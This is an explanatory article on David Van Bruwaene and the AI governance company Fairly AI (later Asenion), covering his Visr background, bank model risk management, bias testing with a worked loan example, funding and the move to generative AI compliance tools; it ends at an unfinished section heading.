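# David Van Bruwaene and Fairly AI: how an AI governance company was built

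## From online-safety software to the founding of Fairly AI, 2014 to 2021

Fairly AI is a Canadian software company that helps organisations check whether their artificial intelligence (AI) systems are fair, safe and lawful. David Van Bruwaene, its chief executive, and Fion Lee-Madan incorporated it in April 2020, with its head office in Kitchener, Ontario. The company took its current name, Asenion, when it bought anch.AI, a Swedish firm in the same business. Benhamou Global Ventures, a venture capital firm, reposted the announcement as *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*.

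Much of the vocabulary in AI governance comes from banking. A bank might use a model, meaning a program that makes predictions from applicants' data, to decide who gets a car loan. If the model is wrong, or staff use it for a kind of loan its builders didn't intend, the bank loses money or turns away people who would have repaid. The chance of such harm is called model risk, and model risk management is the bank's routine for documenting, testing, approving and monitoring its models.

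Suppose the bank has a policy that no model goes live until someone outside the team that built it has tested it. A control is a specific check that puts a policy into effect and leaves evidence. Here, the control might be a release system that keeps the model switched off until the tester's signed report is on file. Governance, risk and compliance (GRC) is the wider work of setting such rules, finding and reducing risks, and showing that the organisation meets its legal and internal requirements.

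Fairly AI sells software that does part of this work for AI. *FAIRLY End-to-End AI Governance Platform*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes a system that automates model risk management and applies policies and controls throughout a model's life. The entry repeats the company's mission statement almost word for word, which suggests the company supplied the text. It is therefore good evidence of what Fairly AI set out to sell, but weak evidence of how well the software works.

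### Van Bruwaene at Visr

Van Bruwaene came to AI from philosophy. He has a master's degree in the subject and pursued a doctorate at Cornell University with a minor in cognitive science, according to his page on The Org, an online directory of company staff. A copy of his LinkedIn profile on Icebreaker lists teaching at Cornell between January 2006 and May 2012, and two periods as a lecturer at the University of Waterloo, a short one in 2004 and another from May 2014 to April 2015.

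His connection with the University of California, Berkeley is less clear. He told Made in CA, a site that interviews Canadian business owners, that he studied AI and ethics in graduate school at Cornell and Berkeley. Dataversity's short biography, *David Van Bruwaene*, mentions only "academic relationships" with Berkeley and two Canadian universities.

According to his profile, he joined Visr, a Toronto start-up that made an app for parents, in the summer of 2014. A parent linked the app to a child's accounts on services such as Facebook, Instagram and Gmail, and its algorithms looked for explicit or violent language and signs of mental health problems. Parents saw a post only if the software flagged it. They could mark each alert as a real issue, a false alarm or something they did not care about, and the app adjusted to their answers, according to iPhone in Canada's *VISR App For iOS and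 Android Aims To Help Parents Understand Issues* (2015).

Visr's founder, Robert Reichmann, described the company's method to Harris (2016) in *Insight Into How VISR Uses Machine Learning to Monitor Kids Social Media*. The company picked out indicators of a problem such as bullying, then used machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples, to find which features of language were statistically associated with them. Reichmann acknowledged that it was difficult to tell a figure of speech from a threat and said, "We do our best."

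Van Bruwaene did run Visr, as later biographies say, but probably for a shorter time than his own profile implies. The Icebreaker copy of the profile lists him as chief executive from June 2014. However, iPhone in Canada named Reichmann as chief executive in September 2015, and Harris interviewed Reichmann as founder and chief executive in May 2016. By the time of the sale in 2018, Van Bruwaene was both chief executive and chief data scientist, and Reichmann was chairman, so the handover must have happened between May 2016 and the sale. Van Bruwaene's profile also lists him as lead data scientist from July 2014 to September 2017, which seems a better description of his early years there. The "previous AI startup with a successful exit" he speaks of is a company that he joined and later led.

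The buyer was SafeToNet, a British company that makes software to protect children online. It announced the purchase of all Visr's shares on 1 June 2018, according to *SafeToNet completes cross-border acquisition of VISR*, a notice from its lawyers, Gowling WLG. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit later reported that the parties did not disclose the price. SafeToNet said in its press release that Visr's systems had analysed over 42 million posts and detected more than 600,000 incidents of distress, or roughly one for every seventy posts. The release gives no figure for false alarms, so these numbers show how widely Visr's software was used but not how accurate it was.

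Van Bruwaene stayed on after the sale. His profile lists him as a director of SafeToNet from June 2018, and that August two papers he co-authored appeared at a workshop on online aggression. In *Cyberbullying Intervention Interface Based on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Huang, Inkpen and colleagues (2018) built an interface that identifies cyberbullying in real time. It uses a convolutional neural network, a machine learning model that can detect patterns in short stretches of text. The paper gives his affiliation as SafeToNet Canada. In *Cyber-aggression Detection using Cross Segment-and-Concatenate Multi-Task Learning from Text*, Husseini Orabi, Husseini Orabi and colleagues (2018) proposed a new design for software that classifies text as aggressive or not. The two papers show that he had worked on machine learning research as well as managed it.

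### The compliance bottleneck

Van Bruwaene told Made in CA that the inspiration for Fairly AI came from doing and managing AI research, which had shown him a "bottleneck around compliance". He said automation was the way to clear it. As the rest of the interview explains, when an organisation builds or buys an AI system, its compliance staff must check that the system meets the applicable rules before it can be used. Their policies are written in general terms, and they have no quick way to tell whether a particular system complies. Engineers then either wait or go ahead without an answer.

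He proposes tying each policy to "verifiable controls that operate at the system level". In the car-loan example, a rule against discrimination would become a test that software runs on the loan model, recording the result for the compliance officer. The officer still sets the policy, but the software does the slow work of checking whether the model complies.

This account is plausible but thin. Van Bruwaene names no project that compliance held up and gives no figure for the delay. He presumably has Visr in mind, since it is the only AI company in his career before Fairly AI, but when Reichmann talked about Visr's difficulties in 2015 and 2016, he spoke of children's privacy and gaps in the technology. The Made in CA interview also took place after ChatGPT's success, when a "compliance bottleneck" was much easier to sell than in 2020.

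Lee-Madan tells the story a little differently. She told BetaKit that when Van Bruwaene joined a start-up, nobody else there understood both the technology and "the ethical side of things". In her version, the problem was a gap between kinds of expertise. The two versions are broadly compatible, since a compliance review will go slowly if the reviewers and the engineers cannot understand each other.

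### From research project to company

Fairly AI dates its beginnings to 2015. BetaKit reported that it started that year as a research project involving philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, and was incorporated in April 2020 after long work on the product's concept and design. Douglas Blakey, editor of *Retail Banker International*, gave the same history in nearly identical words alongside an interview with Van Bruwaene. Both articles probably draw on a text from the company, so the second adds little to the first.

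Neither account names a university, funder, collaborator or publication for the project. In 2015 Van Bruwaene was finishing a lectureship at Waterloo and working as a data scientist at Visr, so he was moving among the three fields, and the "project" may have been thinking he did alongside those jobs. The 2018 papers are not evidence of the project, because they deal with detecting abuse and not with how an organisation should govern its AI. The company's account is the only source for the 2015 date.

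The April 2020 incorporation date is better supported. Van Bruwaene's profile also gives that month, as do the notes to Finclusive's podcast interview with Lee-Madan, *Building Fair and Responsible AI Solutions* (2021). This information also comes from the founders, but the sources agree, and an incorporation date is hard to get wrong.

According to the podcast notes, the two met at the Founder Institute, an accelerator that trains and advises people starting companies in some 200 cities. Lee-Madan had been a technical and business leader at ATG, a maker of e-commerce software, before, during and after its takeover by Oracle. She had then worked in late-stage investing and grown curious about younger companies, which led her to the programme. If the notes are right, she probably had no part in whatever happened in 2015, and the two started Fairly AI together shortly before it was incorporated.

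Sources differ on who founded the company. Dataversity and KMWorld's *David Van Bruwaene* call Van Bruwaene "founder and CEO", while his own LinkedIn profile and The Org list him as "Co-Founder and CEO". The Founder Institute's profile of the company names him and his co-founder as co-founders, and the page for Next AI, the second programme they entered, lists both as founders. Both programmes worked with the pair while they were building the company, so their accounts should carry more weight than a speaker's biography. Calling Van Bruwaene "founder" is accurate, but it could mislead readers into thinking he was the sole founder. The idea may well have been his before his co-founder joined.

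Van Bruwaene has been chief executive throughout. Lee-Madan was chief operating officer by October 2021, and the organisers of MWC Barcelona, a trade fair, describe her as the "technical co-founder", with two decades of experience building software. Van Bruwaene was the data scientist, and most likely he brought machine learning and ethics while she brought experience of building and selling large software systems to businesses. He would have learned little about that at Visr, which made an app for parents. No published account describes who designed which parts of the product. Lee-Madan also spoke publicly for the company, including to BetaKit about its investors, marketing and competitors.

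### What the founders said they were building

The Founder Institute profile is the earliest description of the product that can be dated with some confidence. Its exact date is unclear, but the founders were negotiating their first outside investment at the time, and BetaKit reports that the round closed in June 2021. At this stage Fairly AI was a tool that organisations could use to audit their AI systems across all their business units, to "eliminate bias, protect privacy, and ensure transparency of automated decisions".

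Bias was the largest part of the pitch. According to the profile, a model for lending, housing or hiring learns from records of past decisions. If those decisions discriminated by gender, ethnicity or disability, the model will tend to do the same, even if nobody intends it to. The founders looked forward to "AI systems that are less biased than humans", provided that customers had control over them. Still, "eliminate" was a bold word, because an audit can find and measure a bias, but someone has to decide what to change and what to give up in return.

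The same profile contains a more modest idea that lasted better. The founders wanted to collect information about the people, process and technology behind a model in one place, so that a company could produce an "audit trail" for its lawyers and internal risk managers. Such a record is useful even when the model is fair, because the company can use it to prove that someone checked.

In 2021 the founders enrolled Fairly AI in Next AI, NEXT Canada's eight-month programme for AI start-ups, which ran entirely online because of the pandemic. NEXT Canada's *Meet the 2021 Cohort* lists fourteen ventures in the Toronto group. Most of the others were applying AI to a particular field, such as construction or soil management, and Fairly AI was the only one whose business was overseeing other people's AI.

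By then, Fairly AI was described differently, as a company that "keeps your AI responsible and regulated" by extending model risk management to AI, with protocols for ethical risks in fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. Roughly, a fair model does not disadvantage people because of their race or sex, and an accountable one has somebody who answers for it. Transparency means that the people affected can learn that a model is in use and how it works in outline. Explainability is narrower and means that someone can give the reasons for a particular decision, such as a refused loan.

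In the older routine, a bank mainly checks whether a model predicts well enough to rely on. A car-loan model could pass that check and still refuse one ethnic group far more often than another, or refuse people for reasons that no employee could give them. Fairly AI proposed to extend the routine to cover those failures. Bias, which had been the reason for the whole product, became one risk among several. The buyer also changed, from any organisation concerned about the ethics of its AI to a risk department that already had staff and procedures for checking models.

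The meaning of GRC was not yet settled. NEXT Canada gave it as "governance, risk and control", as did Finclusive in October 2021. Dataversity and KMWorld used "compliance" instead of "control", as Fairly AI does now. The difference is slight, though "control" suggests checks that a company chooses to run on itself, while "compliance" suggests rules that others may impose.

Statements of Fairly AI's purpose from these years also differ. In the biographies, the company exists to "promote and protect human rights" at a time of growing concern about AI. In the version that Blakey printed, from 2021 or later, its mission is to help organisations get safer and better models to market sooner, so that "fair and responsible AI" comes into wide use, and it aims to become for AI models what quality assurance is for ordinary software. A customer could want both, but a human rights mission would sometimes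 require telling a customer not to release a model, and a company that promises faster releases has a commercial reason to give that advice rarely.

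## Model risk software for banks, and the case Van Bruwaene made for it

Banks were a sensible first market for Fairly AI because they already did much of its work by hand. A large bank keeps a list of its models, employs people to test them and has committees that approve them. A start-up selling to those people could assume they agreed that models need checking and argue that machine learning makes the checking harder. The number of models was also likely to grow. Blakey published his interview with Van Bruwaene alongside a forecast from the research firm GlobalData that retail banks would spend $4.9 billion on AI platforms by 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2019. That forecast covers spending on AI itself, so it gives little indication of what banks would spend on overseeing it.

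*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, shaped the banks' routines in the United States. It came from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defines a model as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates, which clearly includes a machine learning model that scores loan applicants. It lists both errors and misuse as sources of model risk.

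The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning that people with no stake in a model should examine it critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They expected banks to validate a model before first use, review it at least once a year and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and where it fails.

Before 2011, most banks independently checked only the models that affected their balance sheets or the capital they had to hold, according to PwC's *Model Risk Management of AI and Machine Learning Systems*. SR 11-7 extended these checks to every model that informs a business decision. Regulators elsewhere then issued similar guidance, and most large banks now have routines for such checks. A Canadian start-up could therefore build one product for these routines and hope to sell it in several countries.

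SR 11-7 was the standard when Fairly AI built its first product. On 17 April 2026 the American bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance covers ordinary machine learning models but not generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

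In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC said that it and the other regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", with a section on extending model risk management.

### The three lines of defence

Suppose a bank builds a model to decide car loans. The first line of defence is the team that builds the model and the lending business that uses it. They choose the data and the method, test the model and document their work. The second line is a separate model risk team, which runs its own tests and can restrict the model or block its use. The third line is internal audit, which checks that the process was followed rather than retesting the model. Auditors might pull the files on twenty models to check that each one was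 validated before launch and that the validators were free to object.

PwC describes the division as "three lines of defence". The Federal Reserve and OCC did not use that phrase in SR 11-7, but they gave much the same duties to model owners, risk-control staff and internal audit.

Machine learning creates the most difficulty for the second line, whose staff have to judge a model they did not build. Fairly AI's entry in the OECD catalogue lists three difficulties: explaining how a model gets from inputs to outputs, keeping it stable when conditions change, and ensuring its training data are fair and trustworthy.

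An older credit model might add points for income and subtract them for missed payments, and a validator can read the weights. A machine learning model often has millions of learned parameters, as PwC points out, and a validator could not learn from reading them why the model refused a particular applicant. PwC reports broad agreement that making a model easier to interpret nearly always reduces its performance. It also reports that there is no established best practice for explaining a model.

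Instability can mean that a model trained while interest rates were low misjudges borrowers once rates rise, or that a model that is accurate overall gives erratic answers in unusual cases. SR 11-7 already included tests for both. Validators could compare predictions with what borrowers later did, and change an input slightly to see whether the output jumped.

SR 11-7 offered less help with skewed data. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to check that a model's data were reasonably representative of the bank's portfolio. But if a bank has seldom lent to some group, its portfolio includes few of that group's members, so data that match the portfolio well can still give the model very little information about them. The regulators did not ask banks in SR 11-7 to compare a model's results across groups of customers. They used "discriminatory power" to mean a model's ability to rank good risks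 above bad ones, which they considered a strength.

PwC called the existing routines a "necessary, but not sufficient" starting point for AI. That was more or less Fairly AI's pitch as well.

### The early product

Fairly AI described its product as a set of tools for all three lines. The description Blakey printed lists automated reporting, bias detection and continuous monitoring of model risk, which were supposed to speed up development, validation, audit and documentation. The tools were "API-driven", meaning a bank's other software could exchange data with them directly.

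The developers of the car-loan model would presumably have connected it to Fairly AI's software, which would have run tests, including tests for bias, and written up the results. The validators would have started from that report instead of asking the developers for spreadsheets. After launch, the software would have kept testing the model, and an auditor could later have seen who checked what and when. Dataversity's shorter description mentions "explainable model risk assessment" but no continuous monitoring. The company may have added monitoring later or only reworded its pitch.

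Banks needed help with documentation. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that developers who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and told banks to give them incentives to do so. Software that produces most of the documentation as a by-product of testing would leave developers with little to write.

The OECD entry states that the platform applies policies early in development and that automation "decreases subjectivity". Automation does make people run the same test in the same way, but choosing the test and the acceptable gap still takes judgement. Giving developers and validators the same tool also carries some risk. If the bias test misses a problem, both groups will miss it unless the validators do work of their own.

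A careful bank would have wanted evidence that the software worked. Under SR 11-7, banks were to require test results from the vendors of models and similar products, and to validate their own use of what they bought. Neither the OECD entry nor the descriptions in Blakey and Dataversity include a test result, and the entry's section for use cases is empty. A listing in the OECD's catalogue is not evidence that the software worked either, because the OECD states that the tools in it are "not vetted or endorsed" by the organisation or its member countries.

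### Two checks on the data

In an interview with Blakey from 2021 or later, Van Bruwaene said banks should regularly examine and correct the data they use to train and test their models, and he described two checks.

In the simpler check, the bank counts the people in each legally protected category, such as race, age or gender, to see whether there is "enough data to represent each of these groups with accurate models". In the other, the bank looks for any remaining model inputs that correlate with a protected trait and could have "a potentially adverse or discriminatory impact" on the result. Such an input is called a proxy variable. Van Bruwaene's example was the zip code, the American postcode. He thought people in some neighbourhoods could already feel its effect on algorithms.

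Both checks are sound, though neither was new or unique to Fairly AI. He didn't mention in the interview that a bank can't count its applicants by race, or measure what correlates with race, unless it knows or can estimate each applicant's race. Many lenders don't have that information, and some may not be allowed to collect it.

In an invented example, a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, 800 from people in Group A and 200 from people in Group B. Its model approves 480 in Group A, or 60%, and 84 in Group B, or 42%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

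A common benchmark for such a ratio is the four-fifths rule in American employment regulation. Under this rule, a hiring test deserves a closer look if one group's pass rate is less than 0.8 times the highest group's rate. The bank's model has a ratio of 0.70, which is below that threshold.

Suppose the bank removes group membership from the model's inputs, and the new model relies heavily on postcode. It approves 70% of applicants from the north of the city and 30% from the south, whichever group they belong to. Most of Group A lives in the north and most of Group B in the south.

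| | Approved in the north | Approved in the south | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 420 of 600 (70%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Group B | 42 of 60 (70%) | 42 of 140 (30%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |

The totals are unchanged and the ratio is still 0.70, even though the model no longer has data on group membership and treats neighbours alike. The American Academy of Actuaries calls this kind of effect indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages people with a protected characteristic. Direct discrimination would mean treating an applicant worse because of the characteristic itself. Van Bruwaene's correlation check should catch the postcode, since the postcode tracks group membership and drives the decisions.

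The bank's next step depends on facts that the ratio leaves out. If applicants in the south default much more often, the postcode helps predict risk, though it may be a proxy for income or debt, which the bank could measure directly. If they repay just as well as applicants in the north, the bank is turning away good customers, and a larger share of Group B than of Group A. The ratio is 0.70 in both cases. The National Law Review describes this sort of analysis as a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ, not a theory of discrimination in its own right.

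A better comparison takes applicants' finances into account. Blakey cites one by the news site The Markup, which found that in 2019 American lenders were more likely to refuse mortgages to people of colour than to white people in similar financial circumstances.

The ratio is also unreliable when a group is small. If Group B had only ten applicants and the model approved four, the ratio would be 0.67. One more approval would raise it to 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold. So the representation check matters for measuring bias as well as for training the model. A ratio above 0.8 also doesn't prove that a model is fair, because the model could approve both groups at equal rates while choosing the wrong people in one of them.

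The 0.8 line comes from 1978 guidelines, which treated a ratio below it as a reason to investigate further. Mondaq explains that an employer whose selection method had an adverse impact then had to show through a formal study that the method was relevant to the job. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind their interpretive parts effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October a proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review.

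### Bias, profit and regulation

Van Bruwaene made his public case mostly in the interview and in one signed article, *Bias in AI*, which he wrote after the European Commission published its draft AI law on 21 April 2021. It is the only piece that the trade magazine KMWorld lists under his name. His author pages at Dataversity and Digital Insurance contain only biographies.

The article attributes bias to incomplete data and human prejudice. If a data set contains only two people over six feet tall and both have poor credit, he writes, a model may predict poor credit for all tall people. Prejudice can enter through a designer's choices or through the society that produced the data. His main example is the credit score. Families with less wealth can give their children less financial help, so even careful people from those families may end up with lower scores.

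He then recommends five remedies: diverse teams, analysis of a model's results before release, thorough documentation, continuous monitoring, and support for regulation. Fairly AI sold tools for the middle three. The article mentions the company only in his byline, and the advice is reasonable, but a reader who followed it would want a product much like his. The company had earlier promised to "eliminate bias". In the article, he writes more modestly of ways to "minimize" it, and tells readers to distrust any data scientist who claims a model is 100% accurate.

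Van Bruwaene supports regulation more firmly in the article than in the interview. He writes that supporting and adopting regulation is "critical", and cites an unnamed survey in which 81% of technology leaders who use AI thought government rules would help to define and prevent bias. In the interview, he told Blakey that he had mixed feelings. Banks were hiring specialist teams to find and avoid bias, which he took as a sign of real interest. But he said there was always the profit motive, and "unless there is a regulatory push there will not ...".

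He had a commercial interest in that push. Each new rule gives banks something to prove, and Fairly AI sold software for proving it.

The argument also conflicts somewhat with his claim in KMWorld that bias lowers productivity and hurts return on investment. If bias costs banks money, they should want to remove it without being told to. Both statements are probably partly true. A bank notices when a borrower defaults, but it rarely finds out that someone it refused would have repaid, so the loss from unfair refusals is easy to overlook. The Federal Reserve and OCC made the related observation in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that favour them. The history of SR 11-7 also supports his argument. By PwC's account, most banks looked beyond the models that affected their balance sheets and capital only after regulators issued guidance.

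American regulators have since moved the other way on lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and for almost fifty years its rules, or its predecessor's, recognised an "effects test". Under it, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its results, even if the lender meant no harm. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the test's removal, traces the wording to 1977. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a new rule removed the test from 21 July 2026, but it is unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law. The bureau had by then already stopped using the test in supervision and enforcement and turned to direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes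 to Regulation B* (2026).

The bank in the invented example would now probably face little risk of action by the bureau, unless someone found evidence that it chose postcodes to keep Group B out. If Van Bruwaene was right about the profit motive, American banks will look less hard for gaps like this, and bias detection will be harder to sell to them.

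## Funding, Techstars and the move to generative AI, 2023 to 2024

Until 2023, Fairly AI had done very little marketing. That spring, Lee-Madan told BetaKit the founders hadn't wanted to spend a limited budget on educating buyers. She now saw "product-market fit", meaning that customers wanted what the company had built, and planned to spend the money it had raised on sales and marketing.

### How much the company raised

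BetaKit reported that Fairly AI had raised C$2.2 million (US$1.7 million) in a round led by Flying Fish Partners, a Seattle venture capital firm that specialises in AI and machine learning. The other investors were Backstage Capital, X Factor Ventures, Loyal VC, the accelerator operator NEXT Canada and a few unnamed individuals. According to Lee-Madan, Flying Fish's lead investor had foreseen AI's compliance problem just as Van Bruwaene had.

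The same article lists two earlier sums, US$1.1 million from a pre-seed round (a start-up's first small outside investment) in June 2021 and a $600,000 extension in November 2022. If the extension was also in US dollars, which BetaKit doesn't specify, the two add up to US$1.7 million. Either that was all the company had raised and BetaKit counted it twice, or the company had closed another US$1.7 million round, for a total of US$3.4 million.

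The US$1.7 million is probably the total raised, including the two smaller sums, but the published sources don't settle whether it was a new round. BetaKit gives closing dates for the smaller sums but not for the US$1.7 million, and an undated company profile on Techstars's job board still puts Fairly AI at the pre-seed stage. However, BetaKit also wrote that the company "also" closed the earlier amounts, which suggests a new round. FinTech Global (2023) called the US$1.7 million "fresh funding" and listed the earlier sums separately, but its report adds little evidence because it relies on BetaKit's and gives the 2021 sum in Canadian dollars where BetaKit has US dollars.

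Lee-Madan said the company had not raised as much, or as quickly, as its American competitors, and called the Canadian start-up scene "more conservative compared to Silicon Valley". Her lead investor was American, which fits her point. But not every American rival was far ahead. Trustible, another AI governance firm, had just launched with US$1.6 million, according to FinTech Global.

### Techstars Toronto

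Later in 2023, Fairly AI joined the Toronto programme of Techstars, an accelerator that invests in its start-ups. Techstars announced a class of 24 companies on the theme of "The Global Diaspora", with public presentations on 4 and 5 October. Many of the companies served immigrants, international students or African markets. Techstars listed Fairly AI with the one-line description "Building the compliance layer for AI."

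The phrase suggests software that checks all of an organisation's AI systems against the rules, whoever made them. That is a broader aim than helping a bank's risk team with its models.

The Founder Institute, where the founders had met, announced that Techstars had invested in two of its graduates, Fairly AI and the cyber risk software company ENGAIZ. It did not give an amount. VCBacked, a start-up database, lists a US$120,000 round in July 2023 with Techstars among the investors, which is probably this investment. VCBacked also lists US$120,000 as Fairly AI's total funding, but that total leaves out at least the 2021 round.

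### From bank models to any AI system

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies that had never built a model soon began using generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. This gave Fairly AI many more potential customers, but its routines for banks did not fully suit these systems. A loan model gives each applicant a score or a decision, so a validator can compare approval rates. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and there may be no single correct answer. The company using it has often bought access from a supplier and can't examine the training data or the model's inner workings.

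The company's descriptions of its product changed accordingly. Its earlier entry in the OECD's catalogue covers model risk and the difficulties that validation and audit teams face. Another entry, *Fairly AI Oversight and Risk Management Platform*, mentions neither and offers the product to "technology and policy experts" in general. By the time of the Techstars investment, the company said it applied policies and controls to "in-house and third-party AI systems".

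The Responsible AI Institute, a membership organisation that Fairly AI had joined, gives the most detailed account of the product in an undated notice, *RAI Institute Welcomes New Member*. The notice seems to date from the middle of this change, because it covers suppliers' models but still says that the company "automates model risk management". It says the platform has more than 95 configurable controls but doesn't list them.

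Van Bruwaene's advice to banks left open how to test for bias without access to data on race or other protected traits. The notice describes a feature that addresses this problem, a "sensitive feature escrow service" that lets a customer run bias tests without seeing the sensitive data directly. Presumably the service holds the data and returns only the results. This would protect applicants' privacy, but someone would still have to collect or estimate the data first.

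The notice also offers bias detection "as required by GDPR", the European Union's data protection law. This overstates the law, whose binding articles do not explicitly require testing models for bias, although its preamble calls for measures to prevent discriminatory effects from automated profiling.

### How a written policy becomes a control

Suppose an insurer buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The insurer's policy of keeping personal data confidential is too general for an engineer to test. Turning it into a control takes six steps.

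1. **Rule.** The compliance officer restates the policy for this system: the chatbot must not reveal a customer's name, address or policy number to anyone else.
2. **Test.** Engineers load fictional customers into a copy of the system. Software then sends the chatbot 1,000 prompts that try to extract their details.
3. **Threshold.** The insurer wants good evidence that fewer than 0.5% of such prompts succeed, so it decides that a passing run may contain one leak at most.
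4. **Result.** The first run produces seven leaks and fails. The engineers add a filter, and a new run produces one.
5. **Evidence.** The software stores the prompts, the answers, both results, the dates and the exact versions of the chatbot and filter.
6. **Sign-off.** A named officer reads the report and approves that version for release, or refuses.

The limit of one leak is stricter than 0.5% of 1,000, which is five, because a chatbot with a true leak rate of 0.5% could do better than average by luck. It would leak twice or less in about 12% of runs, and once or not at all in about 4%. A limit of one therefore gives the insurer reasonable confidence that the true rate is below 0.5%. This assumes that each prompt is an independent draw from the kinds of attack the chatbot will face. The calculation doesn't account for tricks that the testers didn't think of.

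Fairly AI's description matches most of these steps. According to the Responsible AI Institute, the platform uses standards and guidelines to create "quantitative acceptance conditions and qualitative reporting requirements". The limit of one leak is a quantitative condition, and a written explanation of who handles complaints about the chatbot might be a qualitative requirement. The platform then automates testing and evidence collection, and produces different reports for different readers.

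As with the bias tests for banks, people still have to choose the rule and the threshold. The sign-off applies only to the version tested, so the insurer needs to run the test again whenever the supplier updates its model. Automation would probably help most with this retesting.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard sets out a similar method. It requires Microsoft's teams to document an evaluation plan for each performance measure, carry it out, record the results before release and decide how often to repeat the evaluation. Fairly AI was offering this kind of process to companies that couldn't develop their own.

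### The Asenion agent

In 2023 Fairly AI introduced Asenion, which it called "the world's first compliance agent for Generative AI". The company later renamed itself Asenion. Fairly AI uses "compliance agent" to mean software that tests an AI system against policies with little manual work. For the insurer, the agent might choose tests for the confidentiality rule, run them and draft the report.

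That is a guess from the name, because public descriptions say little about how the agent worked. The Founder Institute's announcement says it helped data scientists and policy experts adopt AI faster with less risk. The software directory entry *Asenion* also lists a monitoring dashboard, data quality checks and "privacy-preserving mechanisms for external audits". Neither source explains whether the agent used its own language model, how it chose its tests or how often it missed a violation. Missed violations matter because an agent that wrongly passes a system gives the compliance officer false confidence.

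Both descriptions call the company's technology "patent-pending", which means the company had applied for a patent, not that a patent office had examined the invention and found it new. Neither gives an application number or says which part of the technology the application covers. Neither compares Asenion with any other product, so the claim to be first is also hard to assess.

### Smaller customers and a larger aim

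In his interview with Made in CA, Van Bruwaene called the link from policies to verifiable controls the company's "magic sauce". He said his five-year plan was to build an "international cross-industry compliance layer for AI", which would also manage "the supply chain of interconnected AI systems". The insurer's chatbot has such a supply chain. One company may supply the language model, another the search tool that finds policy documents and a third the filter, and a change to any of these parts can alter the chatbot's answers.

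He also said the company was taking what it had learned from "large complex enterprise engagements" to smaller organisations that were "ready to move". He called the large engagements its biggest challenge and said they had "forged us in fire", but didn't say what, if anything, had gone wrong. Large companies tend to buy slowly and ask for changes to suit their own systems, which is hard on a start-up that has raised one or two million.

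Small companies rarely have a bank's three lines of defence. In a start-up of ten people, the engineer who built the chatbot may also run the compliance software and read its report. The software can supply tests and templates, but it can't replace a colleague with the authority to object.

The company offered this market "AI Trust & Safety Compliance-in-a-Box". *Empowering Canadian Innovation*, Van Bruwaene's undated post for the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, describes the product as a package of risk analysis, tailored controls, continuous monitoring and record-keeping. He presents it as part of a mission to "democratise" AI governance by giving companies of all sizes tools that only large corporations could previously afford.

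The company has also used that word in a broader and less believable way than Van Bruwaene did. Its newer OECD entry lists a mission to "democratize safe, secure, and speedy AI across the enterprise" and a goal of giving anyone "control over AI that affects their lives, no matter where they work". The product does not obviously give people that control. Someone who gets a bad answer from an insurer's chatbot has no access to the insurer's compliance software, and benefits only if the insurer uses it well.

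### Customers and analysts

The post is also the closest thing to a customer list from this period. Van Bruwaene praises two Canadian businesses and then writes that Fairly AI serves companies "like" them. Gurulink, a Toronto employment agency, made an AI career adviser called PathPilot, and Suno Wellness made a mental health companion app called Suno.Chat. Both were probably customers, but he doesn't explicitly say so, and he doesn't describe any test of either product or any changes that resulted. BetaKit, FinTech Global and the Founder Institute named no customers in 2023. None of these accounts mentions the banks for which the company first designed its product.

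The company kept some connection with finance. Fintech Sandbox, a non-profit that helps financial technology start-ups get access to data, lists Fairly AI among its start-ups under "Regulatory & Compliance". The listing calls the company an "award-winning pioneer in AI Governance", a phrase also used in Lee-Madan's biography for MWC Barcelona, so the company probably supplied the wording.

There is little public feedback from users. The product's page on SoftwareReviews, a site that collects ratings of business software, shows "Insufficient Data" and offers a gift card of up to $10 for a review.

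Lee-Madan's biography also claims recognition from IDC and Gartner, two large firms that analyse the technology market, but doesn't name the reports. Extruct AI, an automatically generated company profile, says that IDC named Fairly AI a "major player" in AI governance and that Gartner recognised it in "AI Trust, Risk, and Security Management".

The IDC report is presumably its first comparison of AI governance platforms, published in November 2023. IDC sorted suppliers into Leaders, Major Players, Contenders and Participants, according to Virtualization Review's *Microsoft Only Cloud Giant 'Leader' in AI Governance Research Report* (2023). Microsoft and DataRobot (2023), which sells an AI platform, both announced that they were Leaders. A Major Player would be in the second of the four groups, a respectable result for such a small company. Fairly AI's placing is unconfirmed, because the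 full report cost US$20,000 and Virtualization Review's article does not mention the company.

Gartner's recognition is also unconfirmed, and would mean less. Its 2023 guide to the field is open only to subscribers. Combessie (2023), whose own company appeared in the guide, explained in *Giskard mentioned as a significant vendor in Gartner's Market Guide for AI* that it presented "representative vendors". Gartner does not endorse the vendors it lists, according to the disclaimer for the 2025 edition in IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI TRiSM*.

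### Does compliance slow AI down?

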